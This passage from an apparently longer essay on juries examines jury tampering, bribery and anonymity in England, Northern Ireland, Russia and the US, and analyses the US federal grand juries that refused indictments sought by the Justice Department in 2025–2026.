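Officials also kept cases away from juries. The former judge Sergey Pashin described investigators who charged a killing as "infliction of serious injuries" causing death, which carried no right to a jury, instead of as aggravated murder. In 2005 juries heard only about 600 of 1.1 million criminal cases. At the end of 2008 parliament removed terrorism, treason, espionage, mass rioting and several other offenses from jury trial and gave them to panels of three professional judges. These were the crimes in which the government had the most at stake. A reform that took effect in 2018 brought six-person juries to the district courts and let them try the injury charge that Pashin had complained about, but juries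 did not regain the offenses removed in 2008.

Some jurors came under pressure themselves. In the first modern jury trial at Moscow's city court, the judge sent the jury back five times in the hope of a guilty verdict, but it never returned one. When Alexey Pichugin, an associate of the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, stood trial for murder, the judge reportedly dismissed a jury that seemed about to acquit him, and a new one convicted him. In the espionage trial of the researcher Igor Sutyagin, his lawyers said that a former secret-service agent had sat on the jury, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Jackson and Kovalev (2016), in *Lay Adjudication in Europe*, concluded that the legal profession's lack of respect for lay judgment had reduced the Russian jury to a "decorative" institution. Thaman's numbers suggest that this is somewhat overstated for the years he studied, when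 juries acquitted so often that the state had to work to undo the acquittals.

### What a draw adds beside a professional judge

Xin He gives two reasons for the weakness of Chinese assessors. Professional judges know more law and run the proceedings, and the government controls the judges, who control the assessors to protect themselves. The first reason can apply without the second. Research he cites on Germany, a democracy with independent courts, found that lay judges seldom asked questions and usually agreed with the professionals. When they disagreed, the lay judges changed their votes more often than the professionals did.

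The Russian comparison can't isolate the effect of the draw, because jurors differed from assessors in more than how they were chosen. There were twelve of them instead of two, they decided without a judge in the room, and they went home after one trial. The Shaanxi evidence helps separate these factors. If the court had obeyed the rule and drawn two names fairly for every case, the draw would have broken up the small group of regulars and made it harder to place a litigant's friend on the bench. But the new assessors would still not have read the file, would still have depended on the judge to explain the case, and would still have signed minutes of a discussion that never took place.

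Random selection protects a checkpoint only if the people selected make the decision. Russian jurors did, at least until the appeal. Officials who wanted a different result had to change the charge, the court or the jury, or get the verdict annulled, and each of those steps left a public trace. The Shaanxi judge who lost a vote to two assessors got a different result with only a cigarette and a polite explanation.

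## Threatened and bribed jurors, and what anonymity does

The Russian state could undo an acquittal on appeal or keep a case away from juries altogether. A drug gang can do neither, so to change a verdict it has to bribe or frighten jurors. It doesn't know who they are until the draw, but the trial may then last for months, during which they sit a few yards from the defendant and usually go home at night.

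### Northern Ireland's trials without juries

Northern Ireland had 10,628 shootings and 1,382 explosions in 1972, according to the Gardiner Committee's *Report of a Committee to consider, in the context of civil liberties* (1975). That autumn the British government asked a commission under the judge Lord Diplock how the courts could deal with terrorism. The commission reported within seven weeks and recommended that a single judge try terrorist offenses without a jury. Parliament agreed in 1973, and the new courts became known as Diplock courts.

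The commission's *Report of the Commission to Consider Legal Procedures* (1972) gives the intimidation of witnesses as the main obstacle and says much less about jurors, although people often explain these courts as a response to paramilitary threats against jurors. The commission thought that the threat reached jurors too, though to a lesser degree, and that a frightened juror was a bad juror even if nobody meant to harm him. But its chapter on juries describes no particular juror whom anyone had threatened, and it conceded that complaints of plainly perverse acquittals were rare. It argued that the system was under strain and that Parliament should act before it broke down. The commission took most of its evidence in private in London and published none of it, so outsiders couldn't check how much intimidation lay behind the fear.

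It had another reason for distrusting juries. Courts and prosecutors had been drawing jurors from safer areas, which were mostly Protestant, so that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) couldn't easily reach them. Protestants were also more likely to meet the property qualification for jury service, and both sides made heavy use of their right to reject jurors. Republican defendants, who came from the Catholic minority, therefore faced juries that were mostly or entirely Protestant.

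Once juries had been removed from terrorist cases, no new evidence about threats to jurors in those cases could accumulate. In 1982 the government told Parliament that in terrorist cases the problem of intimidation "does not arise in relation to jurors" because there were none (Hansard, 1982). The same difficulty affects the debate today. The Director of Public Prosecutions can now order a trial without a jury in particular cases, and there were 12 such trials in 2023, or 0.8% of Crown Court cases. The Northern Ireland Office's *Non-Jury Trials* (2025) reports that judges knew of no intimidation of jurors or witnesses in the previous two years. Opponents of the measure argue that nobody can show a danger to jurors who no longer sit in these cases. Supporters point to the 212 households that the authorities accepted as homeless because of paramilitary intimidation in 2022–23. The government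 calls the measure temporary, but Parliament has renewed it every two years since 2007, most recently until July 2027.

Diplock courts, where a judge sits alone, appeared to have avoided miscarriages of justice in terrorism cases better than English juries, according to a commentary from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies. English juries had wrongly convicted the Birmingham Six and the Guildford Four of IRA bombings. A Diplock judge has to give reasons for a conviction, and the defendant can appeal without asking permission. The weakness is that the Director decides whether there will be a jury. Approval isn't automatic, since the Director granted 20 requests for a trial without a jury in 2023 and refused three, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007 (Extension of Duration)* (2025). But a faction that controlled the prosecution service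 could choose to face one appointed judge instead of 12 strangers.

### Four trials for one robbery

John Twomey was the defendant in England's first modern Crown Court trial without a jury. Three earlier attempts to try him with a jury had failed. The case concerned the theft of £1.75 million by armed robbers from a warehouse at Heathrow Airport in February 2004. His first trial began in 2005, and he fell ill within days.

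The second trial lasted more than six months, and by the end only ten jurors were left. They told the judge that they had reached "a very strong majority decision" on every count. English law lets a jury of ten convict by nine to one, but a jury of nine must be unanimous. After a holiday weekend one juror said he was under stress and refused to come back, and the remaining nine couldn't agree. The court's account doesn't suggest that anyone had threatened him, but a faction could use the same rule. It needs two holdouts to block a verdict from ten jurors, but if it frightens one into leaving, it needs only one holdout among the other nine.

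In December 2008, more than five months into the third trial, the prosecution told the judge that someone was approaching two jurors. He discharged the jury, and the prosecution asked for a trial by judge alone. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a judge must order one if there is evidence of a "real and present danger" of jury tampering and if tampering is so likely, despite every reasonable protection, that the interests of justice require a trial without a jury. The judge must be as sure of both conditions as a jury must be of guilt.

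The police offered two ways of protecting a new jury through a six-month trial. The first would cost about £1.5 million and occupy 32 officers. The court would call jurors by number and keep them out of sight of the public gallery, and the defendants would lose their bail. The second would cost about £6 million and occupy 82 officers, or £500,000 and nearly seven officers for each juror. The trial judge passed the decision to a senior colleague, who thought the cheaper plan sufficient. The Court of Appeal overruled him in *R v T & Ors* (2009), finding that even the larger operation would leave jurors open to pressure through their families, and that it would be unfair to make them live under such guard for six months. A judge sitting alone convicted all four defendants in March 2010, six years after the robbery, as the legal blogger ObiterJ (2010) recorded.

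The defendants never saw the evidence that someone had tampered with their jury. Three courts examined it in private, and each found it convincing. The Court of Appeal argued that disclosing it might endanger lives, and that if the law always required disclosure, the prosecution might have to drop the case, so the tamperers would succeed. That is a strong argument when the tamperers are robbers. But a government that disliked juries could easily use secret evidence of tampering to get rid of one, and the defendant's main protection would then be the independence of the judge who read it.

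The Court of Appeal also wanted to make tampering less worthwhile. Discharging a jury normally leads to a new trial, so tampering can at least gain a defendant a delay. The court therefore told judges who discover tampering partway through a trial to finish the case alone unless the circumstances are unusual. In a second case that year that reached the Court of Appeal, intelligence about tampering arrived the day after the jury retired to consider its verdict. The judge dismissed the jurors and began writing a verdict himself.

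Trials without juries have remained rare in England. *The prosecution of organised crime*, an article comparing English and Irish law, identifies only one that had begun without a jury since the power to hold such trials took effect in 2006. Courts have usually decided that modest protection for jurors would be enough. The article quotes a 2003 estimate that four or five trials a year needed round-the-clock protection for jurors, but the court service kept no central count of retrials caused by intimidation.

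### Cash for a vote

In the United States a conviction in a criminal trial needs all 12 jurors, so one bribed juror can prevent it. In April 2024 seven people went on trial in Minneapolis, accused of stealing more than $40 million from a child nutrition program through a scheme centered on the nonprofit Feeding Our Future. The court had kept the jurors' names from the public but not from the defendants. Shortly after jury selection, some of the defendants and their associates began researching one juror online, watching her home and tracking her movements, according to the IRS's *Man sentenced to 120 months' imprisonment for role in bribing a juror* (2026). Prosecutors said the group picked her because she was the youngest juror and belonged to a minority, and hoped she would persuade the others that the case was racially biased, according to Blaze News' *Feeding Our Future scammer CRIES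 in court before being sentenced* (2026).

On a Sunday evening in June, before closing arguments had finished, a woman left a gift bag containing $120,000 at a juror's house and promised more for a vote to acquit. The juror called 911. The judge dismissed the juror, sequestered the others and jailed the defendants for the rest of the trial. The jury convicted five of the defendants and acquitted two.

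The plotters couldn't trust their own courier either. They had raised $200,000, and the courier, Ladan Ali, later admitted that she had planned to steal all of it. According to Sahan Journal, the plotter who was supposed to film the handover drove her to the house himself, so she took only $80,000, leaving $120,000 for the bribe. Said Farah, one of the two defendants whom the jury acquitted, had helped to gather the money and received more than six years in prison for the bribe. Another plotter, Abdiaziz Farah, got ten years for it on top of 28 for the fraud. But $120,000 is a small sum to pay for a chance of avoiding a sentence that long, so harsh penalties for bribery may not deter a defendant who expects to spend decades in prison anyway.

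In another attempt, in Brooklyn in November 2025, three men offered a juror up to $100,000 to vote not guilty in the drug trafficking trial of Goran Gogic, a former heavyweight boxer. They made the offer between jury selection and the start of the trial. The FBI had tapped the phone of one of the men and recorded the three discussing payment in cash (A&E, 2026). The judge dismissed the jury just before opening statements and ordered that the next one be anonymous (Click2Houston, *Alleged plot to bribe a juror with $100,000*, 2025). All three men had pleaded guilty by the following year. Gogic, who denies the drug charges, was still awaiting trial in February 2026.

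The Athenians made it hard for a briber to check whether a juror had voted as agreed. Juries that must be unanimous lose that protection. A guilty verdict reveals that all 12 jurors voted to convict, so a juror who took a bribe to acquit could not hide that he had broken the deal. If the jury deadlocks 11 to 1 and the count gets out, the other jurors know who the lone dissenter was.

Both these plots failed, which is how the public learned of them. Successful bribes usually stay secret, so the known cases can't show how often bribery works. In 1987 a federal jury in Brooklyn acquitted John Gotti, the head of the Gambino crime family, of racketeering. One of the jurors had been bribed, which came to light only because Gotti's deputy, Salvatore Gravano, changed sides years later and told prosecutors that George Pape had sold his vote for $60,000. The jury was anonymous, but that didn't prevent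 the bribe, because Pape approached the family himself through a Gambino associate he knew.

### After the vote

Threats made after a verdict can still punish the jurors who gave it and warn future ones. In August 2023 a grand jury in Fulton County, Georgia, indicted Donald Trump and 18 others over attempts to overturn the state's 2020 election result. Georgia is unusual in the United States in requiring indictments to list the grand jurors, as The New York Times explained in *Officials investigate threats against Trump grand jurors in Georgia* (2023). Within days people were sharing some of the jurors' photographs, social media profiles and possible addresses and phone numbers online, and some urged others to harass them. The sheriff's office began investigating threats. Prosecutors then asked a judge to bar anyone from publicizing the identities of future trial jurors in the case, Michigan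 Public (2023) reported.

The secrecy that normally covers American grand juries would have prevented most of this, but Georgia printed a list of the jurors' names. In other cases, people find the names even though they are secret. In September 2026, a jury in Plymouth, Massachusetts, deadlocked in the trial of Lindsay Clancy, who had killed her three children. Eleven of the twelve jurors wanted to find her not criminally responsible. The judge sealed the jurors' names indefinitely, but people had already identified some of them through other sources, and police had charged someone with secretly recording jurors as they left the courthouse, according to *Judge in Lindsay Clancy Trial Orders Jurors' Identities to Be Sealed Indefinitely* (Fredly, 2026).

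The holdout's name became public as well. Clancy's lawyer then asked for his phone and criminal records and an interview with him. *From Holdout to Hunted*, by the law professor Turley (2026), called this close to "virtual stalking". A defense lawyer has a legitimate reason to find out whether a juror lied during selection or discussed the case with outsiders. But a future lone holdout will know that holding out can lead to such requests, and pressure on jurors can come from people who aren't criminals.

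### How anonymous juries work

In the 1977 trial of Leroy "Nicky" Barnes, a Harlem heroin dealer, a federal judge in Manhattan kept the jurors' names and addresses secret even from the lawyers. Lawyers usually treat this as the first fully anonymous jury in the United States. The jury convicted Barnes, and on appeal the defense argued that lawyers can't sensibly accept or reject jurors without knowing who they are. In *United States v. Barnes* (1979) the appeal court upheld the judge, reasoning that jurors who fear for their families can't weigh the evidence freely.

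Federal courts have since settled on a two-part test. There must be strong reason to believe that the jury needs protection, and the judge must take reasonable precautions to limit the harm to the defendant. To decide whether the jury needs protection, judges consider whether the defendant belongs to organized crime or another group able to hurt jurors, whether he has tried to interfere with a court before, how long a sentence he could receive, and how much publicity there is. To limit the harm to him, they question jurors at length about their backgrounds and attitudes without asking who they are, and often give them a harmless explanation for the secrecy, such as keeping the press away.

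Courts can hide jurors to different degrees.

| Who or what the court restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| The public doesn't learn the names, but the parties do | Trump's criminal trial in New York, 2024 |
| The lawyers and parties don't learn them either | Barnes, 1977 |
| Marshals also collect the jurors from a secret meeting place each day | E. Jean Carroll's civil suit against Trump, 2023 |
| Jurors live in a hotel under guard until the verdict | Gotti's second racketeering trial, 1992, which ended in his conviction |

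The Feeding Our Future jury had only the mildest protection, which is useless against defendants who want to bribe a juror, because they have a list of the names. Stronger forms are more expensive and have other drawbacks. Defense lawyers object that jurors who are kept anonymous will conclude that the defendant is dangerous, even if the judge tells them the reason is to keep reporters away. Anonymity also makes it harder for either side to look into a juror's friends, and the prosecutors in Gotti's case needed to know about Pape's friendship. The legal scholar Nancy King argued in *Nameless Justice* (1996) for making anonymity routine in criminal trials. If every jury were anonymous, jurors would have no reason to take anonymity as a sign that their defendant is dangerous.

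In *The Effects of Juror Anonymity on Jury Verdicts* (1998), D. Lynn Hazelwood and John Brigham had students deliberate as mock juries, some anonymous and some not. When the evidence was strong, the anonymous juries convicted about 70% of the time and the others about 40%. The experiment was based on the theory that people who can't be identified feel less responsible and act more harshly. But the figures would also fit if named jurors avoided justified convictions because they would have to answer for them. The experiment doesn't show which group's verdicts were right, and the students were judging an invented case, so they had no reason to fear retaliation from a gang.

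Little later research has followed it up, and real trials are a poor substitute. Judges choose anonymity for defendants with violent associates and long records, so a higher conviction rate among them would not show what effect hiding the jurors' names had. For anyone who wants to use anonymous panels as a checkpoint, the direction of the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

### Finding a juror from a face

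Withholding a juror's name protects them only if their identity is hard to work out. At Trump's New York trial, the judge excused a juror before the case began because friends and relatives had recognized her from details in news reports. Jurors answer questions about their work and neighborhood in open court, and a few of those details may be enough to identify someone.

Anonymous jurors can still be identified by their faces. In 2024 two Harvard students linked camera glasses to a face search engine and people-search sites, and showed that they could find a stranger's name and home address within minutes of looking at him. Federal courts ban photography, but nobody can ban it on the street outside, as the secret recording in Plymouth shows. The English police proposed screening the jurors from the public gallery for Twomey, but a screen hides jurors only from strangers in the gallery, because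 the defendant has to be able to see the jury.

A faction that knows a juror's name can often buy the juror's address from a data broker. Police said that the man accused of shooting two Minnesota legislators and their spouses in June 2025 had a handwritten list of data broker websites. When lawyers designed the anonymous jury in the 1970s, someone who knew only a juror's face had to follow the juror home from court. Today a photograph may be enough to find the address. Anonymity's protection therefore depends more on the length of the trial than it used to, because a faction that needs an hour to find a juror still gains nothing if the jury votes that morning, as juries did in Athens.

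Anonymity also doesn't protect jurors from people inside the courthouse, such as a clerk who meets them every day and doesn't need to look them up. In South Carolina, the court clerk interfered with the jury in the murder trial of the lawyer Alex Murdaugh, according to Law360's *Murdaugh Loses Jury Tampering Suit Against Ex-Court Clerk*.

### Judges as targets

The US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, counted 564 threats against them in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 509 the year before. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for jurors. A count of threats can't show how many judges changed a ruling because of a threat.

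In 2020 a lawyer who had appeared before Judge Esther Salas went to her New Jersey home dressed as a delivery man, killed her son Daniel and wounded her husband. In 2025 strangers sent unordered pizzas to the homes of many federal judges, some of them in Daniel's name, to show the judges that someone knew their address. In January 2026 a gunman wounded an Indiana judge and his wife at their home. Police alleged that the gunman was acting for a defendant whose trial was about to start.

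Congress responded to the Salas murder with a law that lets federal judges have their home addresses removed from data brokers' listings, a right jurors don't have. Federal judges also get help with home security, and guards when the marshals think a threat is serious, but most judges go home without an escort. State judges usually have far less protection. The marshals work for the Justice Department, so a judge who rules against a president depends for safety on people who answer to that president's attorney general.

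In Northern Ireland, the state moved the danger from jurors to judges. The IRA shot dead a judge and a magistrate in their homes on the same morning in 1974, killed another judge outside a church in 1983, and blew up Lord Justice Gibson and his wife in their car in 1987. The courts kept sitting and convicting. Unlike people summoned for jury service, the judges had armed protection and had chosen the work knowing the risk.

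### Whom it is cheaper to threaten

How hard a group is to capture depends mainly on how many of its members have to give in. If each person a faction approaches has an independent 50% chance of reporting it and otherwise complies, the chance that none of the *m* people it needs reports it is 0.5ᵐ.

| What the faction wants | People who must give in | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
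| A ruling from a judge sitting alone | 1 | 50% |
| A deadlock in a jury that must be unanimous | 1 | 50% |
| A deadlock in a jury where ten of 12 can convict | 3 | 12.5% |
| An acquittal where ten of 12 must agree | 10 | 0.1% |
| A conviction from a jury that must be unanimous | 12 | 0.02% |

England began to accept majority verdicts in 1967, partly to stop one frightened juror from preventing a conviction. Under the assumptions in the table, that change cuts the chance of an undetected deadlock by three-quarters.

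A faction that wants a deadlock can choose the most vulnerable of 12 jurors, as the plotters in Minnesota tried to do, but in a trial without a jury it has only one judge to work on. The table leaves out this advantage. A deadlock is worth less than a judge's acquittal, though, because prosecutors can usually try a deadlocked case again, while the acquittal is normally final. A judge will also decide other cases for years, and one who has given in once can be pressed again. A juror is therefore the easier target for a gang facing a single trial, but an organization that expects to be in court regularly may find a judge worth the extra effort.

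A faction may have years to learn about a judge's debts and children but only days to learn about a juror's, though a six-month trial removes much of that difference. A judge is easier to protect, however, because the police guard only one household and can use the same equipment and routine for a career. In Twomey's case, they would have had to guard 12 households, then start again with 12 others at the next trial.

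All these comparisons assume that the faction is outside the government and has to search for the people it wants to frighten. Anonymity does little against a faction inside the government, because officials keep the list of jurors' names, and in the most closely guarded American trials federal marshals drive the jurors to court.

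## American grand juries that refused to indict, 2025 and 2026

When the faction trying to capture a federal grand jury is the government, it doesn't have to find the jurors, because its lawyers already meet them in a closed room and choose what they hear. In 2025 and 2026 the US Justice Department asked grand juries to indict several people whom President Trump had publicly attacked, and many others arrested at protests or during federal policing operations. Jurors turned down a surprising number of these requests, and prosecutors then looked for ways to ask again or to avoid needing a grand jury's approval.

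### What the jurors hear

Grand jurors decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person named committed a crime. This standard is much lower than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required for a conviction. According to a commentary in Lawfare, prosecutors may rely on hearsay (second-hand accounts) that a trial jury could not consider. Nobody cross-examines their witnesses, and although jurors can ask questions, no judge or defense lawyer is there to suggest any. John E. Jones III, a former federal judge, told The Conversation that the person under investigation can try to give evidence but almost never does, because of the risk of self-incrimination.

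Most panels are smaller than the maximum of 23. According to the Pew Research Center, they averaged nearly 20 people in the 2024 fiscal year. On a panel of 20, nine refusals are enough to block an indictment.

The public hears much less about refusals than about indictments. Jurors return an indictment to a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge) in open court. They have to report a refusal only if the person already faces a charge, and the judge doesn't have to publish the report. Salky (2026), in *Criminal Case Tracker Observations on Year One*, a study for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, found that refusals became public haphazardly, through court notices, defense lawyers' motions or leaks. In March 2026 the chief judge in Washington ordered that a magistrate judge be told of every refusal, and the federal court in Chicago has adopted a similar rule.

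### How rare refusals used to be

The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics last published figures on grand jury refusals for 2016. Grand juries indicted roughly 55,000 people that year and refused to indict six, or about one refusal for every 9,000 indictments, according to Pew figures in Davis Vanguard's *Federal Grand Juries Defy 'Rubber Stamp' Reputation* (2026). Some accounts make refusals look even rarer by dividing the six by more than 150,000 criminal matters, but many of those matters never reached a grand jury. The most refusals in any year of the last decade of published data was 23, out of 68,413 cases in 2007, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026).

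Salky points out that the bureau counted only refusals that led prosecutors to bring no charges. Its figures would therefore omit a refusal if prosecutors then won an indictment from a second grand jury or charged a misdemeanor instead.

Just Security's *Zero Evidence* counted at least 18 publicly known refusals between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau recorded more than that in 2007 alone, but it used prosecutors' own records from the whole country, while the 18 are only the refusals that became public, so neither count can establish how much the national rate has risen. The best comparison comes from Washington, where Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui wrote in November 2026 that the grand jury had refused more cases in the past year than in the previous ten years combined. Zuesse (2026), in *U.S. federal judge describes and exposes President Trump's utter incompetence*, reprints that part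 of Faruqui's opinion.

Attorney General Todd Blanche says grand juries regularly refuse to indict under every administration, particularly in political cases. Joyce Vance, who spent 25 years at the Justice Department and never had a grand jury turn her down, called his claim "ludicrous", according to Chapman's *Blanche brushing off bungled plan to indict Dems outrages ex-prosecutor*. Jones could not recall a refusal in almost 20 years as a judge.

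### The refusals

The table lists the best-known cases.

| Date and place | Whom prosecutors wanted to charge | Jurors' response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Washington | Sidney Reid, over an alleged assault on federal officers whom she was filming | Three refusals | Misdemeanor charge, then acquittal |
| August 2025, Washington | Sean Dunn, for allegedly throwing a sandwich at a federal officer | One refusal | Misdemeanor charge, then acquittal |
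| 25 September 2025, eastern Virginia | James Comey, a former FBI director, on three counts | One count refused, two approved | A judge dismissed the indictment |
| 4 and 11 December 2025, Norfolk and Alexandria, Virginia | Letitia James, New York's attorney general | Two refusals | The department is appealing the dismissal of an earlier indictment |
| 10 February 2026, Washington | Six Democratic members of Congress | One refusal | Trump later renewed his demand for charges |
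| 27 October 2026, Washington | Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide | One refusal | No new attempt known |
| 30 October 2026, Washington | A person accused of voting in two places in 2024 | One refusal | No new attempt known |

The Washington cases began in August 2025, when the administration sent federal agents and National Guard troops into the city. By September, jurors had refused to indict in at least eight of the resulting prosecutions. Most of those cases involved alleged assaults on officers or threats against the president, but jurors also rejected some ordinary charges. Three of the nine Washington cases in Salky's list for the administration's first year involved a convicted felon accused of possessing a gun.

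In Los Angeles, prosecutors brought at least 38 felony cases over the protests of June 2025 and reportedly obtained only seven indictments. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that grand juries there repeatedly refused to indict, but Salky could not confirm any refusals in the court records. In Chicago, grand juries refused to indict in three cases from an immigration crackdown that autumn.

Career prosecutors in Virginia reportedly found too little evidence of mortgage fraud by Letitia James. Their US attorney resigned, allegedly under White House pressure, and the administration replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, a former personal lawyer of Trump's. Halligan obtained an indictment of James from a grand jury on 9 October 2025, but in November a judge dismissed it, ruling that Halligan's appointment was unlawful. Prosecutors then asked a grand jury in Norfolk to indict James again, and a week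 later they asked one in Alexandria, but both refused.

The six members of Congress had appeared in a video telling soldiers they could refuse illegal orders, which Trump called seditious. None of them had been charged before the grand jury voted in February, so their case became public only through leaks. Hutchinson had testified in 2022 about Trump's behavior during the attack on the Capitol. Richer and Tucker (2026), in *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson*, could not establish exactly what prosecutors alleged, though Republican lawmakers had accused her of lying under oath. The alleged double voter's case also leaked, through four people whom *The New York Times* interviewed, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026).

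### Charges that grand juries approved

Grand juries also indicted some of the president's best-known critics. The Virginia panel that refused one count against Comey approved two others. In April 2026 a grand jury in North Carolina indicted him for threatening Trump, because he had posted a photograph of seashells arranged to read "86 47". ("86" is slang for getting rid of something, and Trump is the 47th president.)

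Don Lemon, a former CNN anchor, is the clearest exception to the pattern. In January 2026 he livestreamed a protest that interrupted a service at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, where one of the pastors was a senior immigration official. A magistrate judge, who is an appointed official, found no probable cause to charge him, and neither the district's chief judge nor the federal appeals court intervened for the prosecutors. A grand jury of randomly selected citizens then indicted him, according to CBS News' *Don Lemon seeks dismissal of criminal civil rights charges, claiming vindictive prosecution*.

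That doesn't prove the jurors were wrong. According to FOX 9's *Don Lemon, other independent journalists seek to have St. Paul church protest*, prosecutors argue that Lemon knew about the protesters' plans, kept them secret and so became part of the operation, while his lawyers say he went only as a journalist. But the jurors heard only the prosecutors' account before they voted.

### Why jurors refused

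Grand jury secrecy makes any explanation of the refusals uncertain. *The New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *Grand Juries Reject Charges Under Trump Crackdown* (2025), thought it all but impossible to know precisely why the early ones happened. One juror may doubt that an assault took place, while another believes that it did but thinks a felony charge is absurd for a thrown sandwich. If both vote against indictment, people outside the room can't tell their reasons apart.

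Grand juries may have refused to indict because they were getting weaker cases, not because jurors had changed. Prosecutors used to reject weak cases themselves. According to a Politico report quoted in Techdirt's *Welcome To The Resistance… Grand Juries?* (2026), they turned down more than 25,000 cases from investigators in 2016, which is about 4,000 for every case that a grand jury stopped. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq argues that the old indictment rate therefore reflected prosecutors' caution more than jurors' obedience.

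There is good evidence that prosecutors' screening of cases became weaker. Under the Justice Department's manual, as Reason notes, prosecutors should bring charges only if they will probably have enough evidence to convict, so a case without even probable cause should not have reached a grand jury. In Los Angeles, the top federal prosecutor reportedly overruled senior colleagues and told staff to disregard the manual. In Washington, prosecutors moved to dismiss 20 of the 95 cases they had started by criminal complaint over eight weeks in 2025. In the previous decade, they had dismissed fewer than 20 of more than 4,000.

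The other common explanation is local politics. The Advocate points out that Washington's grand jurors live in a city that voted overwhelmingly against Trump. The city's US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, has blamed the public for her failed indictments. Salky could confirm refusals in only three of the 94 federal districts, and most were in Washington, which fits this explanation. However, courts in the other 91 districts may not have disclosed any.

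The Mondaq commentary cites the two Virginia refusals as evidence that the resistance extended beyond one hostile city, but this evidence is weak because Norfolk and Alexandria both lean Democratic. Trial verdicts are more useful. Salky found 13 jury trials on charges of assaulting or interfering with immigration agents, and ten ended in acquittal, compared with about one in seven federal trials normally. Some of those juries sat in Kentucky, Florida and eastern Washington State, far from the capital's politics. Trial jurors demand more proof than grand jurors do, but they also hear from the defense, so their verdicts suggest that many of the cases were weak.

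Weak cases alone can't explain the refusals, because a panel that deferred to prosecutors would have approved those too. The jurors must also have been willing to say no. But they did not stop every weak case. In four of the ten trials that ended in acquittal, a grand jury had approved a felony charge. Nobody knows how many weak cases grand juries approved in these two years, so we can't judge from the refusals how reliably jurors rejected them.

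Weaker screening is the best-supported explanation, since trial juries and judges in several states rejected similar cases. In Washington, jurors' politics may well have contributed to the refusals. That would be a problem even for people who welcome these refusals. If 60% of a jury pool would never charge someone on their own side, a panel of 23 drawn from it would refuse to indict that person about 84% of the time, however strong the evidence was.

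### Asking again

After a grand jury refuses to indict, prosecutors can present the same case to another one. After the vote on the six members of Congress, *The Washington Post* noted that Pirro's office could try again, according to The Week's *Grand jury rejects charging 6 Democrats for 'orders' video*.

Suppose 30% of the pool would approve any charge the government brings and nobody else would. The formula used for an Athenian court then gives a panel of 23 about a 2.1% chance of producing the 12 votes needed to indict. If each panel has a chance *p* of indicting, the chance that at least one of *m* independent panels indicts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. For ten panels this is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 20%. The government would need 32 panels for an even chance.

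| Share of the pool that would approve | One panel | At least one of three | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 20% |
| 40% | 16% | 41% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |

Repeated attempts help most when the pool is nearly evenly split. If 40% of the pool supports the government, it will usually fail with one panel but succeed with at least one of ten. Low attendance reduces its chances, because absent jurors can't supply the 12 votes needed. If only 20 jurors are present and 30% of the pool is loyal, the chance of an indictment falls to 0.5% with one panel and 5% with ten.

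The same reasoning shows roughly what the public thought of a case. If half of Washington's pool had found the felony charge against Sidney Reid convincing, three independent panels would all have refused it one time in eight. If 60% had found it convincing, the chance would have been less than half of 1%. A clear majority of the pool therefore probably did not agree with the prosecutors.

Real attempts are not independent, because prosecutors can improve their presentation after each refusal, and later jurors may have read about earlier refusals. Each attempt also takes time, and the deadline for bringing charges may pass. Jones considers a second attempt risky for prosecutors because they can lose twice in public. That risk is smaller where refusals remain secret, which is a good reason for courts to record them.

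Prosecutors who fail to get an indictment from one grand jury sometimes get it from another. In Washington, one grand jury refused to indict a man named Wilson for illegally possessing a gun, but a separate grand jury later approved the charge. The case was still dismissed in April 2026, according to Just Security's *Federal Criminal Cases Dismissed in the District of Columbia* (2026).

### Avoiding or influencing the jurors

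Prosecutors can also take a case to another court's grand jury. After a federal grand jury refused to indict Kevontae Stewart on a gun charge in September 2025, they got an indictment from a grand jury of Washington's local court. Faruqui rejected it, but the chief judge ruled that the city's unusual legal status allowed the practice.

The choice of district matters for investigations too. In practice, prosecutors largely control a grand jury's power to demand documents, and they can issue subpoenas in its name without showing probable cause. In May 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a demand for a California hospital's records on children's gender-related care, and the next day it issued a nearly identical one through a grand jury in northern Texas. A federal judge in California blocked the second demand and found that the department had moved to a court it considered friendlier.

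In October 2026 the department charged two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, with lying to Congress, using a criminal complaint instead of a grand jury indictment. Prosecutors normally use complaints in urgent situations, such as when a suspect may flee. They announced the charges 11 days before the midterm elections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Cannot Be Ignored'*. Judge Faruqui held a hearing, found no probable cause and dismissed the case on 2 November, writing that the government was "afraid" of the grand jury. The department disagreed with the ruling and can still seek an indictment, as KJZZ's *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (2026) reported.

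The other case was a third attempt to prosecute Comey, this time over an alleged leak to a newspaper in 2016. Prosecutors filed an "information", a charging document that only they sign. *Another Really Bad Day in Court for Trump* (Vance, 2026) explains that prosecutors normally use one for a felony when the defendant has agreed to proceed without a grand jury, which Comey had not. *Trump DOJ Charges Ex-FBI Chief James Comey a Third Time* (Common Dreams) reports that the department said it was only pausing the legal deadline, and that several appeals courts had approved the practice. Vance doesn't think the case could go to trial without an indictment. So the document would give prosecutors more time to get the jurors' approval, but would not replace it.

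At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, remarked that "ham sandwiches are harder to indict these days", according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge hears arguments over James Comey's request*. He was alluding to an old joke that a prosecutor could get a grand jury to indict a ham sandwich. He did not rule that day.

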